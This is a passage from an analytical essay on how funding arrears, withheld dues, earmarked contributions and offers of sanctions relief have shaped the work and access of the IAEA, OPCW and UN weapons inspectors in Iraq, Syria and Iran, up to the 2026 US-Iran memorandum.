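Iran then suspended cooperation with the Agency under a law that took effect on 2 July. The law made further inspections depend on the security of Iran's nuclear facilities and scientists, and on approval by Iran's national security council. The Agency could not provide that security because it could not stop another country from bombing Iran. An Iranian newspaper had called for Grossi to be executed as an Israeli agent, although Iranian diplomats denied that inspectors were in danger.

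The inspectors left safely on 4 July. The immunities agreement entitled them to the same help in getting home during a crisis as diplomats of similar rank. Iran also had a separate duty to let them inspect, and the law suspending cooperation raised the question of whether Iran was meeting that duty, even if no one threatened an inspector.

Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats against Grossi. They also asked Iran to readmit inspectors, among other things, and in August began the process that restored UN sanctions the following month. This was the largest withdrawal of support to follow any of the Iranian incidents, but it was a penalty for Iran's wider nuclear conduct, not for a breach of the inspectors' immunity.

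Some inspectors returned in late August to watch Iran refuel its power reactor at Bushehr, but they did not regain access to the bombed enrichment plants. In November, a text for the IAEA Board expressed regret that Iran had gone five months without providing the information the Agency wanted on its enriched uranium and safeguarded facilities.

An attacking government could promise not to bomb a site while inspectors were there, which would protect them better than immunity from arrest. But the host might delay their departure to use them as human shields, and the attacker would need to know their movements in advance. Inspection agencies therefore tend to withdraw inspectors when war seems imminent, as they did from Iraq in 1998 and 2003.

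Cameras and sensors can keep working after inspectors leave, and the Additional Protocol protects the data they send. But Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and in 2022 it removed cameras that the Agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Even a camera that survived an air strike could not show what had happened to uranium buried in a collapsed tunnel.

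## Conditions on the money that pays the inspectorate

Inspectors with a legal right of entry still need funding to travel. In November 2026 Syria's new government was helping the OPCW destroy chemical weapons left over from Bashar al-Assad's rule. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the organisation might nevertheless have to pause the work because the United States, its largest contributor, had paid only part of its dues.

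### Where the money comes from

Assessed contributions provide almost all of the OPCW's regular budget. The OPCW (2025) approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and asked its members for €80.0 million. The United States owes 22% of that, or €17.6 million. China owes 20.2%, Japan 7.0% and Germany 5.8%.

The IAEA's budget is several times larger. According to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), the United States and China together provide 45% of it, or roughly $250 million, which implies a total of about $550 million. Both countries have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi warned that the Agency could not meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon.

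The OPCW, like the IAEA, takes away a member's vote once the member owes two years' dues, but this does little to deter a state from withholding only part of its contribution. A state that pays half each year takes four years to reach the limit, and it can then keep its vote by paying slightly more.

Members can stop voluntary contributions at any time, and the sums can be large. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a table of American spending approvals, lists $95 million for the IAEA in an account separate from the one that pays American dues. The Agency came to depend on such money partly because its richest members kept the regular budget flat while inspections in Iraq and Iran added to its work. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes how some governments insisted on tight budgets and then paid separately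 for the programmes they considered vital.

National laboratories also analyse samples for the IAEA. A government can withdraw this help, or recall an expert it has lent, without breaking any financial rule, and the Agency may then need months to find a replacement.

### What half the American share would buy

The direct loss from withholding dues is simple to calculate:

loss = budget × the state's share × the fraction withheld

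The Senate's 1997 conditions set a penalty of withholding half of US dues to the OPCW. If the United States withheld half its dues for 2026, the OPCW would lose €8.8 million (€80.0 million × 0.22 × 0.5).

The OPCW planned 210 inspections of chemical plants in 2026. It would cancel about 22 of them if it spread the loss evenly across its whole budget, or about 56 if it took all the money from verification.

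Both estimates are probably too low, because they assume that cancelling an inspection saves its full average cost. The OPCW would still have to pay its inspectors and run its laboratory. Its plans for 2027 include 31 more plant inspections and €963,000 more for verification. That is about €31,000 for each extra inspection, which only roughly indicates the real saving because other costs changed as well. At that rate, cancelling all 210 inspections would save only €6.5 million, and the OPCW would have to cut posts or other programmes to cover the rest.

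The OPCW had already reduced its inspections before the American shortfall. In *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters*, the Indian delegation objected to 210 inspections and argued that the organisation could afford 241 without a larger budget.

Late payment can harm an inspectorate almost as much as non-payment. If a contribution reaches the OPCW too late in the year to be spent, it cannot fund that year's inspections and appears in the accounts as a surplus. The surplus for 2023 was €3.4 million, and the OPCW notes that late dues have historically caused most of these balances. An organisation that cancelled inspections for lack of cash can therefore appear to have had more money than it needed.

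The United States often pays its dues late even when nobody intends to withhold them. Since the 1980s it has paid many international organisations from the budget for its following fiscal year, which begins in October.

### The shortfall of 2026

The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis, may pause Syria work* (2026) quotes the chemical weapons expert Gregory Koblentz as saying that the United States had paid 20% of its 2026 OPCW dues by October. For the unpaid 80%, the formula gives a loss of €14.1 million. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) put the total missing from all members in November at about €20 million. If the United States had paid nothing more by then, it accounted for roughly 70% of the gap.

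In July, the OPCW's financial advisers warned that it might have to start cancelling or postponing inspections by mid-August, according to a letter to Secretary of State Rubio from Koblentz and 18 other experts, reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026). By late November, the organisation had spent its €8 million reserve. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked every division to pause operations from 1 December and revise its plans for 2027.

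The pause also covered some work that donors had partly funded separately, including deployments to Syria. Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but El Balad's *OPCW May Suspend Its Activities in January 2027* (2026, in Arabic) reported that both contributions were earmarked for purposes such as the Syria missions and training, and could not cover the shortfall in the general budget. Even if a donor pays for a team's flights to Damascus, the team still needs salaried staff in The Hague to plan its work and analyse what it finds.

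The American government did not publicly say what the OPCW had to do to receive the rest of the US dues. The State Department told the *Washington Post* that it supported the OPCW's mission, wanted the budget to achieve as much as possible, and continually assessed whether the organisation used taxpayers' money responsibly, according to Prime's *US Has Paid 20% of Its Dues to the OPCW, WP Writes* (2026, in Russian). The OPCW could not meet such general demands by a given date or prove that it had met them. Unless the two sides had privately agreed on something more specific, the United States was withholding money without setting a condition.

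### Israel's credentials and the test-ban inspections

The United States had been much clearer in 1982. That September, IAEA members voted 41 to 39 to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation to their annual conference. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor the year before, and its opponents had just failed to win the two-thirds majority they needed to suspend its membership rights.

The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the IAEA and withheld payments while it reviewed its membership. Congress made further funding conditional on confirmation that Israel could participate fully. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, confirmed this in February 1983, and the United States returned. Since then, American spending laws have repeatedly allowed voluntary contributions to the IAEA only if the Secretary of State finds that Israel is not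 being denied its right to participate.

This threat was easier to satisfy than most because a statement from the IAEA was enough for the United States. The Agency conceded little by making it, since the vote had applied only to a conference that was about to end. But the quarrel was unrelated to the quality of the Agency's inspections, and if it had lasted, a vote on who could take part in a conference in Vienna would have weakened inspections in dozens of countries.

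The United States has limited its funding for the CTBTO's on-site inspections. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for inspection preparations but continued to support the network of stations that detects nuclear explosions. The Obama administration reversed that decision. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018, Congress again restricted funding for the organisation, except for the monitoring network.

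The United States gets useful data from the stations every day, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and the Senate refused to approve ratification in 1999. The limits therefore let the United States pay for the part that benefits it now. If the treaty ever enters into force, its inspectors will need equipment and training that take years to prepare, and other members will have had to pay for whatever the United States did not.

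### The removal of José Bustani

A large contributor may also want to choose who runs the inspectorate. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General, and its members unanimously re-elected him in 2000. Early in 2002 the United States demanded that he resign, accusing him of mismanaging the organisation and acting without consulting its members. The OPCW was already short of money and had cut back its inspections. Press reports at the time said American officials had warned other members that the United States might stop paying if he stayed.

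Bustani refused to resign. A motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council, so the United States called for a special session of all member states. In April they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

He maintained that the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors and might have weakened the American case for war. American officials denied this. The timing fits his account, but some other governments also had complaints about his management, and so many members abstained that the vote is weak evidence of which explanation they believed.

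Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal, reasoning that an international official cannot work independently if member states can end his appointment whenever they like. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

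By then his successor had been in office for a year, and Bustani did not get the job back. The OPCW had to pay for the unlawful dismissal from a budget that all its members fund, so the United States bore only its usual share of the cost. A Director-General who knows this history has reason to be careful with the largest contributor, even without being threatened.

### Paying for the team that names culprits

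For its first two decades, the OPCW could report that someone had used a chemical weapon but usually had no mandate to say who. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to change this, over strong opposition from Russia and Syria. The organisation then set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which has found Syrian government forces responsible for several attacks. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) welcomed the team's latest report, which blames those forces for an attack on Kafr Zita in 2016.

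Russia argued that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could assign blame. After losing the vote on the mandate, it opposed the budget that paid for the team, but members approved the budget that November by 99 votes to 27. According to a foreign ministry announcement carried by MirTesen, Russia has also said it would withhold the part of its dues meant for a body it called an American creation, apparently this team.

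Russia's share of OPCW dues for 2026 is 2.1%. If the team cost €2 million a year, an invented figure, Russia's part would be about €42,000. Other members' dues could easily cover that, so Russia can withhold it in protest without stopping the team's work.

A large contributor could do more harm with the same method, but the harm would still be limited. On the same assumption, the United States would withhold €440,000. To close a unit it dislikes, a state has to withhold far more than its share of that unit's cost, which also damages work it may want to continue. In the budget decision for 2026, the members stressed that states should pay "in full, and without conditions", which rules out both the Russian and American methods.

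### Inspectors paid with Iraqi money

Iraq was liable for the costs of UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, so neither depended on dues. For several years, however, Iraq refused to sell oil on the Security Council's terms, so UNSCOM relied mainly on frozen Iraqi assets.

This changed when the oil-for-food programme began in December 1996. Iraq could now export oil, but the proceeds went into an account controlled by the United Nations, which set aside 0.8% for weapons inspection. In a year when Iraq sold $10 billion of oil, the inspectors therefore received $80 million, almost as much as the OPCW's annual budget today.

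The money made UNMOVIC more independent of individual governments. No national parliament had to approve the funds each year, and Blix could hire his own staff and train them for more than two years before Iraq admitted any inspectors. When the inspectors went back in November 2002, they did not have to wait for pledges.

But UNMOVIC's income now depended on the country it was meant to inspect. Iraq halted its oil exports for a month in April 2002 to protest Israeli military operations, and a much longer stoppage would have drained the commission's reserves. The arrangement also relied on sanctions, because without them the Council would have lost control of the oil revenue. Ordinary Iraqis had a grievance because the money for inspectors came from the same sales that paid for their food and medicine.

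UNMOVIC still had money when the Council closed it in June 2007, four years after the invasion, and the remainder went to the Iraqi government. This way of funding inspections is hard to copy because it required a defeated state with a valuable export and a Council willing to seize the proceeds, and an inspectorate that works by consent has no such revenue.

### Does money buy findings?

Research on international organisations gives good reason to think that earmarked money, which the donor reserves for a particular purpose, affects their priorities. Erin Graham argues in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules also determine who governs. Members that pool their money decide together how to spend it, but when each donor can choose a purpose, a government that would lose a vote can still pay for the programme it wants.

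The OPCW's work in Syria shows how this can happen without any improper pressure. Its members decided to fund the missions mainly through voluntary contributions. Britain alone has given more than £3 million since December 2024. If donors had preferred to pay for training in chemical safety, the organisation would have sent fewer inspectors to Syria, even if the need there had been the same. Monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cost the IAEA about €9 million a year in total, and at first it also relied heavily on voluntary contributions to pay for this.

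Earmarking also adds administrative work. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), found that earmarking made World Bank projects less cost-effective and reduced their performance, which they attribute partly to the extra reporting that donors require. This finding may not apply to inspectorates, since a development project has more room to change its aims than a team sent to count gas cylinders. Still, an inspector who has to report separately to six donors has less time to inspect.

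There is much less evidence that money changes what inspectors conclude. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic and that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. These findings contradicted the United States, the IAEA's largest contributor, two weeks before the invasion. The Bush administration later opposed a third term for the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, but found too little support and dropped its opposition in 2005.

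One defiant report cannot settle whether financial pressure changes what inspectors report, because successful pressure would leave few traces. A cautious official might drop a sentence from a draft without anyone outside the inspectorate knowing. A better test would compare reports on similar evidence before and after a contributor threatened to withhold money, but confidentiality rules prevent researchers from seeing most inspection reports. Donors plainly influence which sites inspectors visit, and therefore which violations they can report.

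### Who pays the penalty

An obvious objection to withholding money is that it punishes the wrong party. If Iran blocks an inspector and a donor responds by cutting the IAEA's budget, Iran gets fewer inspections. The American shortfall of 2026 similarly put work at risk in Syria, which had done what the OPCW asked. By September, Syria had destroyed just over half of the weapons found that year, according to Erath.

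It also harmed the United States, by the US government's own assessment. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified the two affected agencies as directly advancing American security. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, also treats the work at risk as a direct American interest.

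Defenders of withholding reply that large contributors have few other ways to be heard. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* records a long-standing complaint in Washington that the United States provides most of the UN's funding but has minimal influence on the budget. In August 2026, Grossi, then a candidate for UN secretary-general, was asked about American withholding from the UN. He said that he did not find it illogical and that other large contributors privately shared many American complaints, but that assessed dues are an obligation (TASS, *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, 2026).

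The defenders can also point to results. In 1994, after Congress made part of the American contribution depend on an independent inspector general, the UN General Assembly created an Office of Internal Oversight Services. In 1999 Congress offered to pay most of the American arrears if the UN accepted a list of reforms, including a lower American share. The following year members reduced the maximum share of the regular budget that any one member pays from 25% to 22%. The OPCW set up its own oversight office in 1997, within the deadline set by the Senate.

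In each of these cases, Congress named a specific change that the organisation or its members could make, and everyone could see whether they had made it. This supports narrow conditions on management, but gives little support to general non-payment, which tends to produce savings whether or not they are useful. The UN's regular budget for 2026 abolishes 2,900 posts, and IISD reports that the United States praised it as "common sense reform". The cut saves money, but it does not show that the UN now manages its money better.

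An oversight condition also works only if the state never carries out its threat. If the OPCW had missed the Senate's deadline and lost half the American contribution, it would have had fewer inspectors and less money to build an oversight office.

### Protecting the budget

Members can make an inspectorate less vulnerable to one contributor, though every method shifts the cost or the control to somebody else.

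| Safeguard | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reserve | Pay for inspections while dues are late | Runs out if the contributor does not pay |
| Multi-year fund | Carry money from one budget to the next | Parliaments usually approve money a year at a time |
| Cap on one member's share | Reduce the loss if that member stops paying | Others have to pay more |
| Escrow | Put disputed money beyond the reach of both sides | Someone has to decide when to release it |

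The OPCW aims to keep a reserve of €8 million to €9 million, roughly half the American contribution. That covers a payment six months late, but not one that is still 80% unpaid at the end of the year. To operate for a full year without American money, the OPCW would need a reserve of about €17.6 million, and members would have to provide the difference.

Rules on unspent money can help an inspectorate at no extra cost. In June 2026 the UN General Assembly decided that members can no longer demand the return of unspent funds before they have paid their dues, according to The Manila Times' *UN changes budget rule to cope with financial crisis* (2026). Until then, the UN had sometimes had to return money it had never received. The OPCW has also created a special fund for its Syria mission, and the fund's balance can carry over from year to year. Such funds let an inspectorate sign longer contracts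 and keep experienced staff, but this one began with only €438,498.

A cap would have to apply to China as well as the United States, since the two owe almost equal amounts. If the OPCW limited each member to 10% of its budget, the other members' dues would have to rise by about 38% to keep the budget unchanged. Few would welcome that. The two largest contributors might also lose interest in the organisation if they paid no more than Japan or Germany might one day pay.

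Escrow suits a dispute over something specific, such as an unfinished oversight office. The contributor would pay the contested amount into an account held by a third party, which would release it to the inspectorate once an independent auditor confirmed that the office was working. The contributor would keep some influence but gain nothing by inventing new complaints, because it would already have paid. The inspectorate would still need a reserve to cover the gap until the money arrived. If the contributor could appeal the auditor's decision to the members, it could delay the release for another year by asking for a vote.

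## Sanctions relief as the price of access in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Sanctions hurt the state that keeps inspectors out, whereas withholding dues hurts the inspectors themselves. A promise to lift sanctions can be worth billions of dollars to the state's government, and outside powers have made that promise to Iraq and Iran. Syria opened its chemical weapons sites in 2013 to avoid an American attack, and most of its sanctions relief came 12 years later, after the government that had used the weapons fell.

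The bargains differed in what they offered and in who decided whether the inspected state had kept its side.

| Bargain | Offer | Access required | Judge of compliance | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | End of the oil embargo | Any site, without notice | Security Council | Embargo continues |
| Iraq, 1999 | Suspension of civilian trade sanctions, 120 days at a time | Any site, record or official | Chief inspectors, then the Council | Sanctions return automatically |
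| Syria, 2013 | No American attack | Any site | OPCW and the Council | New Council vote, open to veto |
| Iran, 2015 | End of most nuclear-related sanctions | Declared sites, and disputed ones within 24 days | IAEA, then the parties | UN sanctions return unless the Council votes otherwise |
| Iran, August 2025 | Delay in the return of UN sanctions | Renewed IAEA inspections | Britain, France and Germany | UN sanctions return |
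| Iran, June 2026 | Oil waivers at once, other relief later | IAEA supervision of uranium dilution, with no date | Not specified | Not specified |

### Iraq and the oil embargo

Resolution 687 of April 1991 set separate terms for lifting the bans on Iraq's exports and imports. Under paragraph 22, the ban on exports, chiefly oil, would lapse once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a much wider test. Iraq could therefore argue from the text that disarmament alone should restore its oil income.

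In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift sanctions on Iraq while Saddam Hussein held power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The United States could block relief because paragraph 22 of Security Council Resolution 687 required the Council's agreement, which any permanent member could veto. France and Russia wanted to reward partial progress, but paragraph 22 provided no relief for partial disarmament.

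Iraq gave the sceptics good reasons to delay sanctions relief. In mid-1995 it threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of August. Then Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm. If the Council had lifted the embargo that spring, it would have rewarded a false declaration.

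By 1998 the promise of relief had lost most of its influence on Iraq. In February, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan persuaded Iraq to admit inspectors, accompanied by diplomats, to eight presidential sites. He promised only to bring the sanctions issue to the Council's full attention. In August Iraq halted inspections of new sites. The Council offered to review Iraq's record comprehensively if Iraq resumed cooperation, but the United States would not let the offer include a commitment to apply paragraph 22. The Council set out its terms on 30 October, and Iraq stopped working with UNSCOM the next day.

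Iraq backed down two weeks later, with American bombers already on their way, and inspectors regained access for a month. In mid-December Richard Butler reported that Iraq was still withholding documents and blocking some visits. The inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The bombing ended inspectors' access for almost four years.

### The second offer to Iraq

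Under resolution 1284 of December 1999, Iraq no longer had to finish disarming before it received any sanctions relief. The Security Council intended to suspend the bans on civilian imports and exports for renewable periods of 120 days.

However, even a cooperative Iraq would probably have waited more than six months for relief, which the Council would then have had to renew three times a year. UNMOVIC and the IAEA had up to 60 days after starting work to list the remaining tasks. Iraq also had to show 120 days of cooperation, counted only from when both bodies had reported that their monitoring system was fully operational.

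The relief was also worth less than it seemed because the same resolution removed the limit on how much oil Iraq could sell under the oil-for-food programme, whether or not it admitted inspectors. Iraq also earned money outside UN control by smuggling oil and taking secret payments from its trading partners. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, estimated this illicit income at about $11 billion between the Gulf War and 2003. The Council had good humanitarian reasons for letting Iraq sell more oil, but each concession left the Council with less to offer in return for inspections.

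Iraq rejected the terms for almost three years. On 12 September 2002, President George W. Bush warned the UN General Assembly that action would be unavoidable if Iraq did not comply. Four days later, Iraq said inspectors could return without conditions. In November, the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" in resolution 1441 and warned of "serious consequences", but offered no new sanctions relief. By mid-March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 700 inspections, and Iraq was destroying missiles that could fly farther than the Council allowed.

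Of the three countries, Iraq provides the clearest evidence that a threat of force can open a country to inspectors, because the offer of sanctions relief stayed the same while the threat grew. The Iraqi government cooperated, but the United States invaded and overthrew it before the inspectors had finished.

The embargo may have done more to disarm Iraq than to open it to inspection. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and that Saddam's main goal was to end sanctions. But Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons secretly and kept poor records, so inspectors could not verify the destruction.

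### Syria's bargain of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the two powers agreed on terms in Geneva on 14 September. Syria's reward was that the United States held back its attack. The two powers did not offer to lift the American and European sanctions that dated from the government's repression of protests in 2011.

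Resolution 2118 required Syria to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site. The OPCW reported to the Security Council every month. The Council promised that if Syria broke the terms, it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. But that would need a second resolution, which Russia could veto.

Syria gave up more of its chemical weapons programme than it ever had under threat of sanctions. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and handed them over months late, and other countries finished destroying them in January 2016. The OPCW also oversaw the destruction of the production plants Syria had declared.

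But the OPCW soon doubted that the declaration was complete. Syria amended it repeatedly as inspectors found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared and munitions it could not account for. By late 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues, and 19 were still open. Government forces had also begun using chlorine as a weapon, an ordinary industrial chemical that the bargain could not remove from the country.

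The Security Council never imposed the promised penalty on Syria. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. In April, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired missiles at the air base it said the attack had come from. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and in November Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. In 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, but this did Syria little harm.

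The US threat of force in 2013 was most effective against the weapons Syria had declared. Inspectors could count those, so a missed shipment would be obvious. Hidden weapons involved no deadline that Syria could be seen to miss, so they gave the United States no similar occasion to act. Once the declared chemicals were gone, few governments wanted to consider war again.

### Relief for Syria's new government

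Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days, and Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, warned that such strikes could destroy evidence. In February 2025 he met Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who promised to cooperate. OPCW teams began visiting sites the next month. The organisation had a list of more than 100 sites to check, far more than Assad had declared.

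The United States and the European Union lifted sanctions on Syria without waiting for the OPCW to certify that its chemical weapons were gone. In March 2025, according to press reports, American officials gave Syria a list of conditions for partial relief, which included destroying any remaining chemical weapons. In May Donald Trump announced that he would lift sanctions without requiring Syria to meet those conditions first. The European Union ended its economic sanctions the same month, and in December Congress repealed the Caesar Act, the harshest of the American sanctions laws.

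The new government gave access anyway. It had no reason to protect Assad's secrets and good reason to find the weapons before somebody else did. It had little to lose from being inspected (C in the earlier test was close to zero), so even a small reward would have been enough. Syria after 2024 is therefore weak evidence that relief secures access. By 2026, lack of money hindered the OPCW's work more than the Syrian government did.

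### Twenty-four days to settle a dispute with Iran

The parties to the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. To obtain sanctions relief, Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, reduce its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and fill the core of a reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the required steps, and the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions the same day.

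The deal also set deadlines for settling disputes over places that Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at one of them, it would first ask Iran for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the deadlines ran from the date of that request.

Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to settle the question. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or by a vote of any five members. Iran had three more days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The Western members held five votes, so they could overrule Iran, Russia and China together.

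If Iran still refused, any other party could start a separate complaint, which the commission and foreign ministers normally had 35 days to resolve. The complaining party could then notify the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Diplomats called this "snapback". As under resolution 1284, a permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block their return. The whole process would have taken about 89 days from the first request for access.

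Critics argued that Iran could clean a building in 24 days, and the limit was much longer than the 108 hours allowed for a challenge inspection of a chemical site. Defenders replied that uranium is very hard to remove completely, and in 2019 the IAEA did find traces of it at a warehouse in Tehran that Iran had emptied the year before. Their argument is weaker for weapons research that uses no nuclear material, such as computer modelling. No party is publicly known to have taken an access dispute to the commission, so nobody can say how well the procedure would have worked if Iran had firmly refused access.

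### When the United States left

The snapback procedure protected the other parties if Iran broke the deal, but Iran had no equivalent protection if the United States did. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and reimposed American sanctions. Three months earlier, his director of national intelligence had said publicly that Iran was complying (Acton 2026, *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*).

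The other parties stayed in the deal, but they could not replace the lost relief. American sanctions threatened any foreign company that bought Iranian oil or handled the payments, and most large companies valued the American market more than the Iranian one. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million.

Iran kept within the deal's limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages. Inspectors kept their wider access for longer. In December 2020, days after gunmen killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol unless the other parties restored oil and banking relief within about two months. The government stopped applying it in February 2021, 33 months after the withdrawal.

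The IAEA then negotiated a temporary arrangement with Iran. Iran would keep the recordings from some monitoring cameras for three months, hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions, and erase them if it did not. Iran had begun to set its own conditions, offering evidence in exchange for sanctions relief.

The delay makes it hard to say exactly why access shrank. Losing sanctions relief gave Iran a grievance and removed the main benefit of openness. The killing of Fakhrizadeh, which Iran blamed on Israel, also helped the law's supporters in parliament. But the law dealt with sanctions, which suggests that restoring relief could have kept the protocol in operation.

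### The European offer of August 2025

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the bombing of June 2025, citing safety and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France and Germany could still trigger snapback, but that power would expire on 18 October.

The Europeans offered to extend that deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its highly enriched uranium, and resumed talks with the United States. Iran rejected the offer, arguing that the Europeans had no right to use a deal whose benefits they had failed to deliver. The Europeans started the 30-day process on 28 August.

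Iran then made a partial concession, signing an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September on how to restart inspections. The Europeans considered this too little because it set no early date for visits to the bombed plants. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but the Security Council rejected it, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. In late October, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reported that Iran and the IAEA had still not put the Cairo agreement into effect. Iran declared the agreement over in November, after the IAEA Board passed another resolution criticising Iran.

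The condition on access was clear enough, and Iran could have met it on its own. The condition on talks also depended on the United States, and the Europeans could not promise that it would negotiate in good faith or refrain from bombing Iran again while talks continued. The offer was also very small. Iran would have given up its main secret, the location of its uranium, to postpone a penalty for six months.

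Snapback reimposed the sanctions as its designers intended, but it did not restore inspectors' access. Once the sanctions were back, the Europeans had used their strongest threat. They could offer to lift the sanctions again, but that would require a new Security Council resolution.

### What the 2026 memorandum gave inspectors

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil. The United States kept Iran's ports under blockade after an April ceasefire. On 17 June, Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war.

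American officials read the text aloud to reporters, and *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) published a transcript. The United States would immediately allow Iranian oil sales and begin lifting the blockade. It would also release frozen Iranian funds and help draw up a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. All other sanctions would end on a schedule set in a final deal, which the two governments hoped to reach within 60 days.

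The only reference to inspectors was in point 8, under which Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be agreed. The memorandum did not give the IAEA a date, a list of sites or a right to enter the bombed plants. Under point 13, talks on these matters would start only after both governments had begun the immediate steps, including the oil waivers and the release of funds.

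Officials immediately disagreed about what Iran had accepted. Two days before the signing, Vice President JD Vance said the Agency's role in destroying the uranium was "spelled out very clearly", according to Guldogan's *Vance says nuclear inspectors to return to Iran under peace deal* (2026). American envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran had invited Rafael Grossi and would let him bring American inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran to allow nuclear inspections by UN, US officials, Steve Witkoff says*. Iran's foreign ministry dismissed reports of an invitation, according to *Iran rules out IAEA inspections of war-damaged nuclear sites* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV.

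Grossi reasoned that inspectors would visit because his staff could not supervise the dilution of uranium without inspecting it. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, answered the same day that Iran would decide such questions only in a final agreement, and only after the other side had acted to end all sanctions. *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reports both statements.

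The version that Iran's official news agency released, which Xinhua summarised in Global Times' *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026), matches the American reading on these points, so the two governments were working from the same text. Grossi was right that supervision would eventually require access, but Iran had the better case on timing, because point 8 left the method to be settled in the final deal. Point 9 also required Iran to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, which in June 2026 meant that no inspector could enter the enrichment plants.

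Acton had predicted this kind of trouble the day after the signing. In 2003 Iran promised European governments that it would suspend "all uranium enrichment", and the deal collapsed within a year because the two sides disagreed about whether that covered making centrifuge parts. A second deal, in 2004, failed over the meaning of "objective guarantees". He contrasts both with the 2015 deal, which specified limits, inspections and benefits over 159 pages. His argument explains the quarrel of June 2026 well, but the United States left the 2015 deal despite its precision.

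### Twenty days of oil relief

The oil licence, the memorandum's main reward, was due to run until 21 August but lasted less than three weeks. On 7 July the United States accused Iran of attacking three commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, resumed air strikes and cancelled the licence. An American official called the memorandum "entirely performance-based", according to Hindustan Times' *US revokes Iran oil sanctions waiver, resumes strikes*.

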